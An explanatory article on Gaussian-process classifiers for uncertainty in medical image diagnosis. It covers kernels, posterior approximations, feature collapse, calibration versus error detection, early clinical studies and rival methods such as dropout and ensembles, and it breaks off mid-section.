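# Gaussian-process uncertainty in medical image classification and its use by clinicians

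## What a Gaussian-process classifier reports about a medical image

In medical imaging, a Gaussian-process classifier is a statistical model that assigns an image to one of several diagnoses and measures how well its training data support the answer. It reports a probability for each diagnosis and a spread around that probability. Raw pixels are a poor basis for comparing images, so the classifier usually works on an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces to summarise an image.

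The spread matters because an ordinary network doesn't report one. If a network labels an image of tissue "tumour, 97%", the pathologist cannot tell from that number whether the training data held a thousand similar images or none. *A Review of Uncertainty Estimation and its Application in Medical Imaging* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that screens eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. The system still gives a probability score for a poor photograph or one unlike the training set, but that score is unreliable.

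The fault lies in how such networks compute confidence. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) explains that the usual output layer measures how far an image lies from the boundary between diagnoses, not how far it lies from the training examples, and an image can be very far from both. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) starts from an earlier theorem about the most common type of network, which shows that when almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, the network's confidence in some class tends to 100%.

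### From similarity to a probability

A Gaussian process (GP) starts from a rule for similarity, the kernel. The most common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two embeddings, $\|x-x'\|$ is the distance between them, $\ell$ is a lengthscale and $s^2$ an amplitude. The kernel equals $s^2$ for identical images and is nearly zero for very distant ones. In *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) classify small squares of lymph-node tissue as tumour or normal, and set $\ell$ to roughly the median distance between training images. At that distance the kernel is 61% of its maximum, and it falls to 1% at about three times that distance.

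The kernel governs a latent function $f$, which assigns every possible image a real number, high for tumour and low for normal. Before any labels are added, the model gives the values of $f$ at any finite set of images a joint Gaussian distribution, with mean zero and covariances equal to the kernel values. This prior assumes little more than that similar images have similar values of $f$.

Training data then narrow the range of plausible functions. The arithmetic is simplest when the data are noisy measurements of $f$ itself, the case with which Ebden (2008), in *Gaussian Processes for Regression*, begins. The posterior mean $m$ and variance $v$ at a new point are

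$$m = k_*^\top K^{-1} y, \qquad v = k_{**} - k_*^\top K^{-1} k_*$$

where $y$ holds the measurements, $K$ the kernel values among the training points (plus noise), $k_*$ the kernel values between the new point and the training points, and $k_{**}$ the value at the new point alone. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance starts at its prior value and loses whatever the training points account for. Ebden works through six measurements taken between −1.5 and 0 and predicts the value at 0.2. The prior variance is 1.70, and the six points cut it to 0.21, with a mean of 0.95. Move the new point out to 5 and every entry of $k_*$ is practically zero, so the mean drops back to 0 and the variance climbs back to 1.70.

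A diagnosis is not a measurement of $f$, only a yes or a no. Williams and Barber (1998), in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, handled this by passing $f$ through the sigmoid $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$, which turns 0 into 0.5, 2 into 0.88 and −2 into 0.12. The predictive probability for a new image $x_*$, given training data $D$, averages the sigmoid over every value of $f_*$ that remains plausible:

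$$p(\text{tumour} \mid x_*, D) = \int \sigma(f_*)\, p(f_* \mid x_*, D)\, df_*$$

Earlier methods typically used a single best value of $f_*$ and ignored the uncertainty around it. Yes-or-no labels make the posterior non-Gaussian, so the integral has no exact solution and practical classifiers approximate it. Zheng and colleagues draw 1,000 samples of $f_*$, put each through the sigmoid and average the results. The standard deviation of these values is the predictive standard deviation, the second part of the classifier's output, but Zheng and colleagues evaluate only the average. The standard textbook for the full theory is Rasmussen and Williams (2006), *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, which covers classification in chapter 3.

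### The same probability for different reasons

If the posterior of $f_*$ is roughly Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$, a short formula comes close to the integral:

$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

The factor $\pi/8$ comes from replacing the sigmoid with a similar curve, the cumulative normal distribution, whose average over a Gaussian has an exact formula. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) sets out the steps: stretching the normal curve until its slope at zero matches the sigmoid's slope of 1/4, averaging it over the Gaussian, and swapping the sigmoid back in. MacKay, in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, called the effect of averaging "moderation" because it pulls the most probable classifier's output towards 0.5.

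The table applies the formula to four images. Its last column gives the probabilities at one standard deviation of $f_*$ below and above its mean, a range that contains about two thirds of the posterior samples.

| Latent mean $m$ | Latent variance $v$ | Predictive probability | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.72 | 0.27 to 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
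| 0 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.05 to 0.95 |

With a latent mean of 2, extra variance lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.72. This moderation is useful, but a reader who sees only the 0.72 cannot recover the mean and variance from it, because a latent mean of 0.94 with almost no variance gives the same figure. With a latent mean of 0, the probability stays at 0.5 whatever the variance, which Kristiadi and colleagues prove as a general property of the approximation.

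In Ebden's example, the mean fell to zero as the variance rose. The same happens for an image far from all the training images, so its probability ends up at 0.5. The image of atypical cells, on which the training labels split evenly, has about the same probability. The probability alone therefore can't distinguish an unfamiliar image from an ambiguous one, but the spread can, because it is larger for the unfamiliar image.

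The amplitude $s^2$ limits the spread, since the latent variance never exceeds it. A variance of 9, for example, needs an amplitude of at least 9. Zheng and colleagues fixed the amplitude at 1 and did not test other values, so even a wholly unfamiliar image would get a band of only 0.27 to 0.73. Predictive standard deviations therefore have no absolute scale, so it makes little sense to compare them between classifiers with different amplitudes.

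The doubt about the ambiguous image is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the image or its label. More training images of the same sort would not remove it. In brain MRI, *DUET-Net* attributes it to indistinct tumour boundaries, imaging artefacts, and blending of tissues at the tumour's edge. In close-up photographs of skin, *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models* lists hair, reflections and uneven lighting as causes. The doubt about the unfamiliar image is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data and shrinks as such data are added. For example, a classifier trained on adults' chest X-rays has high epistemic uncertainty about a newborn's. A second reader or a further test may help with the ambiguous image. The newborn's X-ray needs to be read by a human now, and the next training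 set needs to include X-rays of newborns. *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* makes the same point about remedies and notes that there has been rather little medical research on epistemic uncertainty.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given kind of measurement. Measuring additional features can reduce it (*JUCAL*, 2026), so a second stain may resolve a case that the routine stain leaves uncertain. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in dividing uncertainty into these two types and proposes a replacement. *Position* (2025) cites work showing that common definitions can conflict and that practical estimates of the two can be strongly correlated.

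One reason for such a correlation in a GP classifier is that the sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. With a latent variance of 0.1, the band around a latent mean of 0 is 16 percentage points wide, but the band around a latent mean of 4 is only about one point wide. The predictive standard deviation is therefore larger for images with predicted probabilities near 0.5, even when the training data cover both regions equally well. The latent variance, taken before the sigmoid is applied, is a better measure of whether an image is unfamiliar.

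### Distance in which space?

This account of epistemic uncertainty depends on the variance growing with distance from the training data. For an RBF kernel with amplitude 1, Liu and colleagues write the latent variance as $1 - k_*^\top V k_*$, where $V$ is a fixed matrix that the training data determine. As an image moves away from all training images, each entry of $k_*$ shrinks towards zero, so the subtracted term also shrinks towards zero and the variance rises towards 1.

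That argument holds only in the space where the kernel measures distance. Zheng and colleagues use a 512-dimensional space, which they obtain by compressing the output of Phikon, a network pretrained on about 40 million pathology images. If such a network gave a rare lymphoma nearly the same embedding as ordinary lymphocytes, the entries of $k_*$ would be large and the variance small. The classifier would then return a confident answer about a disease absent from its training data.

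van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, study this failure under the name feature collapse. They trained GP classifiers on small photographs of objects and checked whether the uncertainty was higher for photographs of house numbers. Their score was the chance that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar photograph, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. One existing method scored 0.498 while classifying 93.6% of the familiar photographs correctly. With a network that roughly preserved distances between inputs, the same method scored 0.959. The two runs also used different network architectures, so the constraint may not deserve all the credit, but the lower score is damning either way. High accuracy gave no hint that the uncertainty was worthless.

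Part of the trouble is the training objective. When a network and a GP train together, van Amersfoort and colleagues show, the objective includes a penalty that falls as the features of different images line up, so training itself rewards collapse. A pretrained network that stays fixed escapes this pressure, though nothing guarantees that it keeps apart the tissues a pathologist would. The constraint that both van Amersfoort and colleagues and Liu and colleagues favour keeps the distance between two embeddings within fixed multiples of a meaningful distance between the inputs:

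$$L_1\, d(x_1,x_2) \le \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\| \le L_2\, d(x_1,x_2)$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ now stand for the images themselves, $h$ for the network and $d$ for the meaningful distance. The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound stops trivial changes in the pixels from moving the embedding far. Liu and colleagues add that strict preservation is impossible in practice and probably undesirable, since a network normally compresses its input and must lose something. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still treats feature collapse as a challenge for estimates of this kind.

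### What it means for the numbers to be good

Any claim about a Gaussian-process classifier should specify whether it applies to a patch, a slide or a patient. A scanned slide is too large for most networks to process whole, so software cuts it into *patches*, which measure 96 by 96 pixels in Zheng and colleagues' work. A patch-level prediction concerns one small square of a lymph node. A *slide*-level prediction concerns whether the section contains a metastasis anywhere, and a *patient*-level prediction concerns whether the cancer has spread to the nodes at all, which may take several slides to determine. Good results at one level do not guarantee good results at another. If a classifier wrongly marks one healthy patch in a thousand as tumour, a healthy slide of 10,000 patches will have about ten patches wrongly marked. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their patch-level tests do not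 establish clinical utility for patients.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier gives 200 slides an 80% probability of tumour, about 160 of them should contain one. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

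where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. Zheng and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width and report an ECE of 0.049 on their benchmark PCam, an average gap of about five percentage points. The estimate gets shaky when bins hold few cases.

A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. Liu and colleagues point out that a predictor can ignore its input and still be perfectly calibrated. If 100 of 1,000 slides contain tumour, a program that gives every slide a 10% probability of tumour predicts "normal" with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but it misses every cancer. They therefore prefer proper scoring rules such as the Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities), whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

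*Error detection* is a different property. It measures how well an uncertainty score ranks wrong predictions above right ones. A hospital that can recheck 50 slides a day wants the misread slides among those 50. The program that gives every slide 10% fails completely at this because all its scores are equal. Conversely, a classifier can separate errors from correct answers perfectly and still overstate its accuracy. If it is right on 80% of slides, with 99% confidence whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong, it overstates its accuracy by about 19 points.

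Published work has confused error detection with calibration. *SGPMIL* (2025), which applies a GP to whole slides, reports that the predictive standard deviation is significantly higher on incorrectly classified slides than on correctly classified ones in two datasets, BRACS and PANDA. It concludes that the uncertainty estimates are "well-calibrated". The comparison is fairly weak evidence of error detection, because two groups can differ significantly on average and still overlap heavily. It cannot show calibration, because it involves no observed frequencies. Some of the difference may also come from the shape of the sigmoid, since wrong predictions tend to lie near 0.5, where the standard deviation is larger anyway.

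What happens to the patient depends on how people use the output. *Deferral* is a rule by which the system leaves a case to a clinician instead of deciding it. For example, a screening program might send a blurred retinal photograph to an ophthalmologist without grading it. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025), which concerns models that answer questions about images rather than diagnosis, gives a rule that uses both of a GP's outputs, the probability and the predictive standard deviation. The rule flags a prediction as unsafe if moving the probability up or down by half the standard deviation would carry it across 0.5. A probability of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.30 triggers the flag, but the same probability with a standard deviation of 0.10 does not.

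A clinician *overrides* the AI by deciding against its output, as when a pathologist diagnoses cancer on a slide that the software classified as benign. The pathologist may be right or wrong to do so. Showing the predictive standard deviation beside the diagnosis could make either correct or incorrect overrides more common, and only a study of clinicians at work can show which.

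## Fitting a Gaussian process to image features

Building a Gaussian-process classifier requires choosing what the kernel compares and how to approximate the posterior, which has no exact formula. A bad choice of either can ruin the uncertainty estimates while barely changing the accuracy, so it is easy to miss.

### Choosing the input

Zheng and colleagues fit the Gaussian process to 512-dimensional embeddings instead of raw pixels. A colour patch of 96 by 96 pixels is a list of 27,648 numbers, and they argue that kernel matrices carry little information in so many dimensions. Moving the tissue a few pixels sideways also changes most of these numbers without changing the diagnosis. To produce the embeddings, they use principal component analysis to keep the 512 directions in which Phikon's 768 outputs vary most. They fit this compression to the training patches alone, so the test patches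 cannot influence the features.

Phikon stays frozen throughout. The alternative is *deep kernel learning*, which treats the network's weights as part of the kernel and trains them together with the GP:

$$k_{\text{deep}}(x,x') = k\bigl(h_\theta(x),\,h_\theta(x')\bigr)$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. In *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025) list pretraining the network and freezing it, pretraining it and then fine-tuning it with the GP, and training everything together from the start. They expect the best option to depend on the architecture and the data. Joint training can adapt the features to the diagnosis, but it can also destroy the distances that the uncertainty depends on.

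### Why the posterior needs an approximation

Let $f$ hold the latent values of the $N$ training images, and let $y_i$ be 1 for tumour and −1 for normal. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(f \mid y) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(f \mid 0, K)\,\prod_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(y_i f_i)}{p(y)}$$

The numerator is easy to compute for any particular $f$. The denominator, the *marginal likelihood*, is the integral of the numerator over all $N$ dimensions, and it has no closed form. If the labels were measurements with Gaussian noise, the numerator would be another Gaussian. A yes-or-no label instead reduces the weight of values of $f_i$ with the wrong sign, which leaves a lopsided distribution.

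The *Laplace approximation*, which Williams and Barber used, replaces this distribution with a Gaussian. It finds the peak of the posterior by Newton's method and takes the Gaussian with the same peak and the same curvature there. The Gaussian's covariance is $(K^{-1}+W)^{-1}$, where $W$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $\sigma(f_i)(1-\sigma(f_i))$, evaluated at the peak.

The peak of a lopsided distribution can be far from most of its mass. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, illustrate this with a single positive label, a prior variance of 25 and the cumulative normal curve in place of the sigmoid. The table shows the calculations for their example, with the positive label standing for a tumour, and the prediction for the training image itself.

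| Posterior | Mean of $f$ | Standard deviation of $f$ | Probability of tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.9 | 3.1 | 0.91 |
| Laplace | 1.9 | 2.3 | 0.77 |
| Expectation propagation | 3.9 | 3.1 | 0.88 |
| Gaussian with the smallest reverse KL divergence | 3.9 | 2.6 | 0.92 |

The Laplace approximation centres its Gaussian on the peak at 1.9, but the exact mean is 3.9, so it understates the probability. Kuss and Rasmussen argue that this problem is general because the peak stays near zero while the bulk of the posterior lies further out, which makes Laplace predictions too cautious. *Expectation propagation* avoids this by going through the images one at a time and matching the mean and variance of each latent value. In *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008) compared these and other approximations with long sampling runs, and they recommend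 expectation propagation in almost every case unless computing time is very short.

The Laplace approximation and expectation propagation both need the full kernel matrix, which has $N^2$ entries. For the 262,144 training patches of PCam, the matrix would take up 550 GB, but the graphics processor that Zheng and colleagues used has 80 GB of memory. Factorising the matrix takes time proportional to $N^3$, so doubling the number of patches multiplies that time by eight.

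### The sparse variational Gaussian process

*Scalable Variational Gaussian Process Classification* (Hensman, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2014) avoids the large matrix by using *inducing points*, a small set of $M$ positions in the input space that stand in for the training set. Let $u$ hold the latent values at these points, $K_Z$ the kernel values among them, and $k_i$ the kernel values between them and image $i$. With 512 inducing points, $K_Z$ takes up about 2 MB.

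Under the prior, $f$ and $u$ are jointly Gaussian. If $u$ were known, $f_i$ would have mean $a_i^\top u$ and variance $k_{ii} - a_i^\top K_Z a_i$, where $a_i = K_Z^{-1}k_i$ and $k_{ii}$ is the prior variance. The approximation keeps this relation and replaces only the unknown posterior of $u$:

$$q(f,u) = p(f \mid u)\,q(u), \qquad q(u) = \mathcal{N}(u \mid c, S)$$

Training adjusts the vector $c$ and the matrix $S$. Averaging over $u$ then gives the latent value of any single image:

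$$q(f_i) = \mathcal{N}\bigl(f_i \mid a_i^\top c,\; k_{ii} - a_i^\top (K_Z - S)\,a_i\bigr)$$

If the labels provided no information, $S$ would equal $K_Z$ and the variance would stay at its prior value. The variance also returns to the prior value when an image lies far from every inducing point, because $a_i$ is then close to zero. The classifier will therefore report fatty tissue as unfamiliar if no inducing point lies near it, even if the training set includes plenty of it.

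To train $c$ and $S$, Hensman and colleagues maximise a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. Write the marginal likelihood as an average over $q$:

$$\log p(y) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q(f,u)}\!\left[\frac{p(y \mid f)\,p(f \mid u)\,p(u)}{p(f \mid u)\,q(u)}\right]$$

The factor $p(f \mid u)$, which contains the only $N \times N$ matrix, cancels. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

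$$\log p(y) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{q(f_i)}\bigl[\log \sigma(y_i f_i)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(u)\,\|\,p(u)\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the *evidence lower bound*. Its sum is larger when the classifier gives the training labels high probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[q\|p] = \int q \log (q/p)$, is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the last term penalises a $q(u)$ that differs from the prior. Each image contributes one term to the sum, so the bound can be estimated from a small random batch. The computation needed for a pass through the data falls from $N^3$ to about $NM^2$. Hensman and colleagues trained a classifier this way to predict airline delays, using data on 5.9 million flights.

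The bound also provides a quick check on the fit. Nickisch and Rasmussen point out that a classifier that has found no pattern gives the $N$ labels a marginal likelihood of $2^{-N}$, the same as tossing a coin for each, or −0.69 per image on the log scale. If the bound is still near this value after training, the lengthscale is usually badly wrong or the optimisation has failed.

The gap between the bound and the log marginal likelihood is the KL divergence from the approximate posterior $q$ to the exact posterior $p$, so maximising the bound minimises $\mathrm{KL}[q\|p]$. This direction is called "reverse" because the average is taken over the approximation rather than the true distribution. The divergence is large if $q$ puts mass where $p$ has almost none, but missing a region where $p$ has mass adds little to it. A Gaussian fitted to a lopsided posterior therefore tends to be too narrow.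 In the one-label example, its standard deviation is 2.6 instead of 3.1, so its variance is about a third too small. The probability hardly changes, from 0.91 to 0.92. The error therefore matters little here to anyone who uses only the probability, but a rule that refers cases to a clinician based on the standard deviation would use a value that is too low.

Zheng and colleagues suspect this effect in their own results. On PCam, their sparse variational GP had an expected calibration error of 0.087, compared with 0.049 for their main classifier, which they fitted by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that samples from the posterior. The variational GP took about 5 minutes to fit, and the main classifier took about 22. The two classifiers also differed in their inducing points and in how the kernel was set, so it is unclear how much of the gap in calibration error comes from reverse KL.

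### Settings that accuracy does not reveal

A few inducing points can be enough when the embeddings already form tight clusters. Van Amersfoort and colleagues classified photographs of ten kinds of object with 10, 50, 100 and 1,000 inducing points, and accuracy stayed between 95.3% and 95.6%. They chose the initial inducing points by clustering the embeddings of 1,000 random training images. Ten points may be too few for tissue, because samples with the same diagnosis can look very different. Tests on familiar photographs also do not show how the variance behaves on unfamiliar images.

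More inducing points don't guarantee better calibration. Zheng and colleagues use selected training patches as inducing points, and tested different numbers of them on a subset of 50,000 patches. Increasing the number from 100 to 500 reduced the error in the approximate kernel matrix from 14.2% to 6.7%, but the expected calibration error rose from 0.045 to 0.053.

The kernel treats all images as unrelated if the lengthscale is too short, and as alike if it is too long. Zheng and colleagues tried lengthscales from 25 to 200; the median distance between patches was about 49. Accuracy stayed between 92.3% and 92.9%, but calibration error was about 0.05 at the two shorter settings and 0.072 at the longest. Because accuracy varied so little, it was a poor guide for choosing the lengthscale. It is better to start from the median distance and compare log probabilities on held-out images.

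### Joint training and feature collapse

Joint training uses the marginal likelihood, or its lower bound, to set the weights of the whole network. For noisy measurements with noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ the logarithm is, up to a constant,

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac12 \log\lvert K + \sigma_n^2 I\rvert - \tfrac12\, y^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y$$

The first term penalizes complexity, and the second measures fit to the data. The penalty usually prevents overfitting when there are only two or three kernel settings to choose. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) argue that it can fail when there are thousands or millions of network weights. They prove that if training also sets the amplitude, the fit term equals $-N/2$ at the optimum whatever the kernel. Any difference in score between trained models must then come from the determinant.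 For two images with amplitude 1, correlation $\rho$ and no noise, the determinant is $1-\rho^2$, which shrinks as the two embeddings move together. The network can therefore improve its score by giving different images similar embeddings. Van Amersfoort and colleagues base their explanation of feature collapse on this argument.

Wilson and colleagues, who introduced deep kernel learning, replied four years later that the argument overlooks something. The best amplitude depends on the labels and on the rest of the kernel. Substituting it back gives the quantity that training minimises:

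$$J = \frac N2 \log\!\Bigl(\frac{y^\top \hat K^{-1} y}{N}\Bigr) + \frac12\log\lvert\hat K\rvert$$

where $\hat K$ is the kernel matrix with amplitude 1, including any noise. The first term brings the fit to the data back in. Without it, they note, ordinary GPs would always choose enormous lengthscales and fit nearly straight lines, which they don't.

Wilson and colleagues are right about the algebra, but their correction does not remove the risk of feature collapse, as the case of two training images shows. If the images have opposite labels, $J$ rises from 0 to 1.47 as their correlation goes from 0 to 0.9, so training keeps them apart. If they have the same label, $J$ falls from 0 to −1.47 over the same range, so training still favors merging them. Images outside the training set do not enter $J$, so nothing in the objective stops the network from giving an unseen rare lymphoma nearly the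 same features as normal lymphocytes.

Ober and colleagues predicted people's ages from 23,708 face photographs. They pretrained a network, then either froze it and fitted a sparse GP on top or kept training the two together. When they raised the batch size from 100 to 200, the lower bound for joint training improved from 1.03 to 1.43, but the average log probability of the correct ages in the test set fell from −4.74 to −10.43. The frozen network had a lower average test error at both batch sizes, although its results varied widely and there were only three runs. With the smaller batches, joint training had the better test log probability, and Ober and colleagues attribute much of the method's earlier success to the random noise of small batches. Averaging over many plausible settings of the weights, instead of training a single one, reduced the overfitting further, but it used more memory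 and made predictions slower.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues caution that even the distance-preserving constraint used in spectral-normalised GPs does not guarantee against collapse, because the layers that shrink an image inside the network do not satisfy it. They also warn that the log probability of an ordinary test set cannot detect collapse, since the set contains only familiar images. A more direct check is to leave one diagnosis out of training and see whether its images get a higher latent variance. For most medical datasets, a frozen, pretrained network is the safer starting point, and joint training is an option if that network's embeddings fail to separate the diagnoses.

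### Early medical uses and what they checked

In the first medical applications, each patient was a single data point, so the kernel matrix was small enough to compute easily. Mourão-Miranda, Oliveira and colleagues (2012), in *Pattern Recognition and Functional Neuroimaging Help to Discriminate Healthy Adolescents at Risk*, scanned the brain activity of 32 healthy adolescents, half of whom had a parent with bipolar disorder, while they looked at faces. A GP classifier told the two groups apart with 75% accuracy from the response to neutral faces in one task. This was the highest accuracy among six conditions, and the lowest was 37.5%.

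They then followed up 13 of the at-risk adolescents. The six who later developed depression or an anxiety disorder had received higher probabilities of belonging to the at-risk group than the other seven. The reported p value is 0.04, but the t statistic of 1.82 corresponds to about 0.05 on a one-sided test and 0.10 on a two-sided one. Even a firmer result would show only that the probabilities rank future patients above the others, and the classifier was not trained to predict who would become ill.

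In *Disorder-Specific Predictive Classification of Adolescents with Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, Lim, Marquand and colleagues (2013) used expectation propagation to distinguish 29 boys with ADHD from 29 healthy boys on structural scans, with 79.3% accuracy. They also trained classifiers with 19 autistic boys in the comparison group, to test whether the pattern was specific to ADHD. They used the whole map of grey matter as input, without a neural network. Comparing scans point by point makes more sense here than in pathology, because software had first aligned every brain to a common template. They scored the probabilities in bits, with 0 for always predicting the proportions in the training set and 1 for perfect and fully confident predictions. This score rewards accurate probabilities, but it mixes calibration with the ability to separate the groups.

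Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021) focused on the uncertainty itself in *Uncertainty quantification in the radiogenomics modeling of EGFR amplification in glioblastoma*. Glioblastoma is an aggressive brain tumour, and some parts of it carry extra copies of the gene EGFR, a drug target. Hu and colleagues predicted these extra copies from MRI texture, using 95 biopsies from 25 patients. For each patient, they tested a model trained on the other patients. They also trained their GP on unlabelled parts of the tumours and selected image features partly to make its predictions more certain. It classified 75% of biopsies correctly, compared with 60% for a standard GP that selected its own features.

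For each biopsy, they tested whether the predicted mean was clearly on one side of the decision threshold, given its standard deviation. Accuracy was 83% for the 72 biopsies with a p value below 0.05, which counted as certain, and 48% for the other 23. On a separate set of 24 biopsies from seven patients, accuracy among the certain predictions was 78%. The test is useful for detecting errors, since the model did no better than a coin toss on the cases it marked as uncertain, but these results are not evidence of calibration. About one certain prediction in six was wrong, and the p value does not give an expected accuracy to compare with that rate. Biopsies from the same tumour are also not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of biopsies.

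The retinal study by Toledo-Cortés, De La Pava and colleagues (2020), *Hybrid Deep Learning Gaussian Process for Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis and Uncertainty Quantification*, had far more images. They fine-tuned a standard image network, Inception-V3, on the EyePACS collection of retinal photographs, froze it, and passed its 2,048 features to a GP. The GP predicted the severity grade, from 0 to 4, as a continuous number, and a prediction above 1.5 meant that the patient needed referral. They chose regression over classification in the mistaken belief that a GP classifier's uncertainty cannot be measured, when it can be measured from samples of the latent function.

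On 8,790 EyePACS test images, the GP's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was 0.977, compared with 0.955 for a neural network on the same features. This area is the chance that a random referable image scores above a random non-referable one. The test set had no images of grades 2 or 3, the referable cases nearest the threshold, so the task was easier than real screening. On Messidor-2, a separate collection of 1,748 images, the GP's area was only slightly higher than the network's, at 0.879 compared with 0.875.

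Toledo-Cortés and colleagues checked the standard deviation only by comparing right and wrong predictions. It was higher for false negatives than for true negatives, and higher for false positives than for true positives. In Gaussian-process regression, the variance depends on the labels only through the choice of kernel settings. The result therefore suggests that the errors lay in parts of the feature space with few training images, but the standard deviation could not have identified images on which graders disagree. On Messidor-2, they changed negative predictions to positive when the standard deviation exceeded 0.84, a cut-off taken from EyePACS. Sensitivity was still only 72%, slightly below the neural network's 74%.

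The table lists the main choices in fitting such a classifier. $N$ is the number of training images and $M$ is the number of inducing points.

| Choice | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen embeddings | One network pass per image, reusable in every later fit | A diagnosis left out of training gets the same low latent variance as familiar ones |
| Joint training of network and GP | Training the whole network; results depend on batch size | The training objective improves while held-out log probability falls |
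| Laplace approximation | $N^2$ memory, $N^3$ time | Probabilities are too close to 0.5 |
| Expectation propagation | $N^2$ memory, $N^3$ time, slower than Laplace | The updates do not settle |
| Sparse variational GP | About $NM^2$ time per pass, $M^2$ per new image | The spread is too narrow, or is wide for common tissue with no inducing point nearby |
| Lengthscale | One fit for each value tried | The bound stays near −0.69 per image, or calibration worsens while accuracy holds steady |

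## Other ways to obtain an uncertainty estimate

Few groups use a Gaussian process (GP) to estimate uncertainty for medical images. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (2022) systematically reviewed 22 papers from 2016 to 2021, of which 16 used Monte Carlo dropout, nine used deep ensembles and two used a GP. Dropout and ensembles are probably more popular largely because they are convenient. They work with networks that developers already have, and Dolezal, Kochanny and colleagues (2023) built dropout uncertainty into *Slideflow*, a free software package for pathology.

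### Rescaling the network's own probability

The cheapest rival keeps the network's own probability and corrects it. A classifier's last layer produces a raw score for each diagnosis, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. *Temperature scaling* divides every logit by the same number $T$ first:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

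Temperature scaling divides the network's logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. A developer picks the $T$ that gives the correct labels of held-out images the highest log probability, without changing the network's weights. If two diagnoses have logits 3.5 apart, the plain softmax gives the likelier one 97%, and a temperature of 2 lowers that to 85%. The method is deterministic, and each prediction takes one pass through the network. *SCALE* (2026), a paper on calibration in pathology, describes it as a strong baseline.

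The GP formula for the predictive probability divides the latent mean by $\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$, which in effect gives each image its own temperature, higher for unfamiliar images. Temperature scaling uses the same temperature for every image. It can repair calibration on average, but with two diagnoses it never changes how the images rank by confidence, so error detection is unchanged. It also can't adjust to conditions that are absent from the held-out images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite images, reports that moderately heavy simulated cloud raised the expected calibration error of one group of models to 0.400, and that the error was 0.403 with temperature scaling.

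### Averaging over many predictions

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step, which discourages the network from relying on a few of them. *Monte Carlo dropout* keeps doing this after training. The software runs the same image through the network many times, with a new random set of units switched off each time, and uses the average output as the probability and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani proposed the method in 2016 and showed that it approximates variational inference over the network's weights.

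Each sample requires its own pass through the network. Medical studies have used from 5 to 50 passes. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 35% with 5 passes and 10% with 50. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a study of outlining structures in medical images, found little benefit beyond 20 to 30 passes. It also notes that the estimate depends on where in the network the dropout layers sit. A more serious problem is that the developer usually fixes the dropout rate in advance, so the spread of the outputs may not shrink with more training data, even though epistemic uncertainty should.

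A *deep ensemble* consists of several networks with the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. Their average is the prediction and their disagreement is the uncertainty. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, points out that this needs no special layers or loss functions. It does need several complete training runs, and five networks take five passes per image. The usual way to measure disagreement uses the entropy $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, which for two diagnoses is 0 bits at certainty and 1 bit at 50%:

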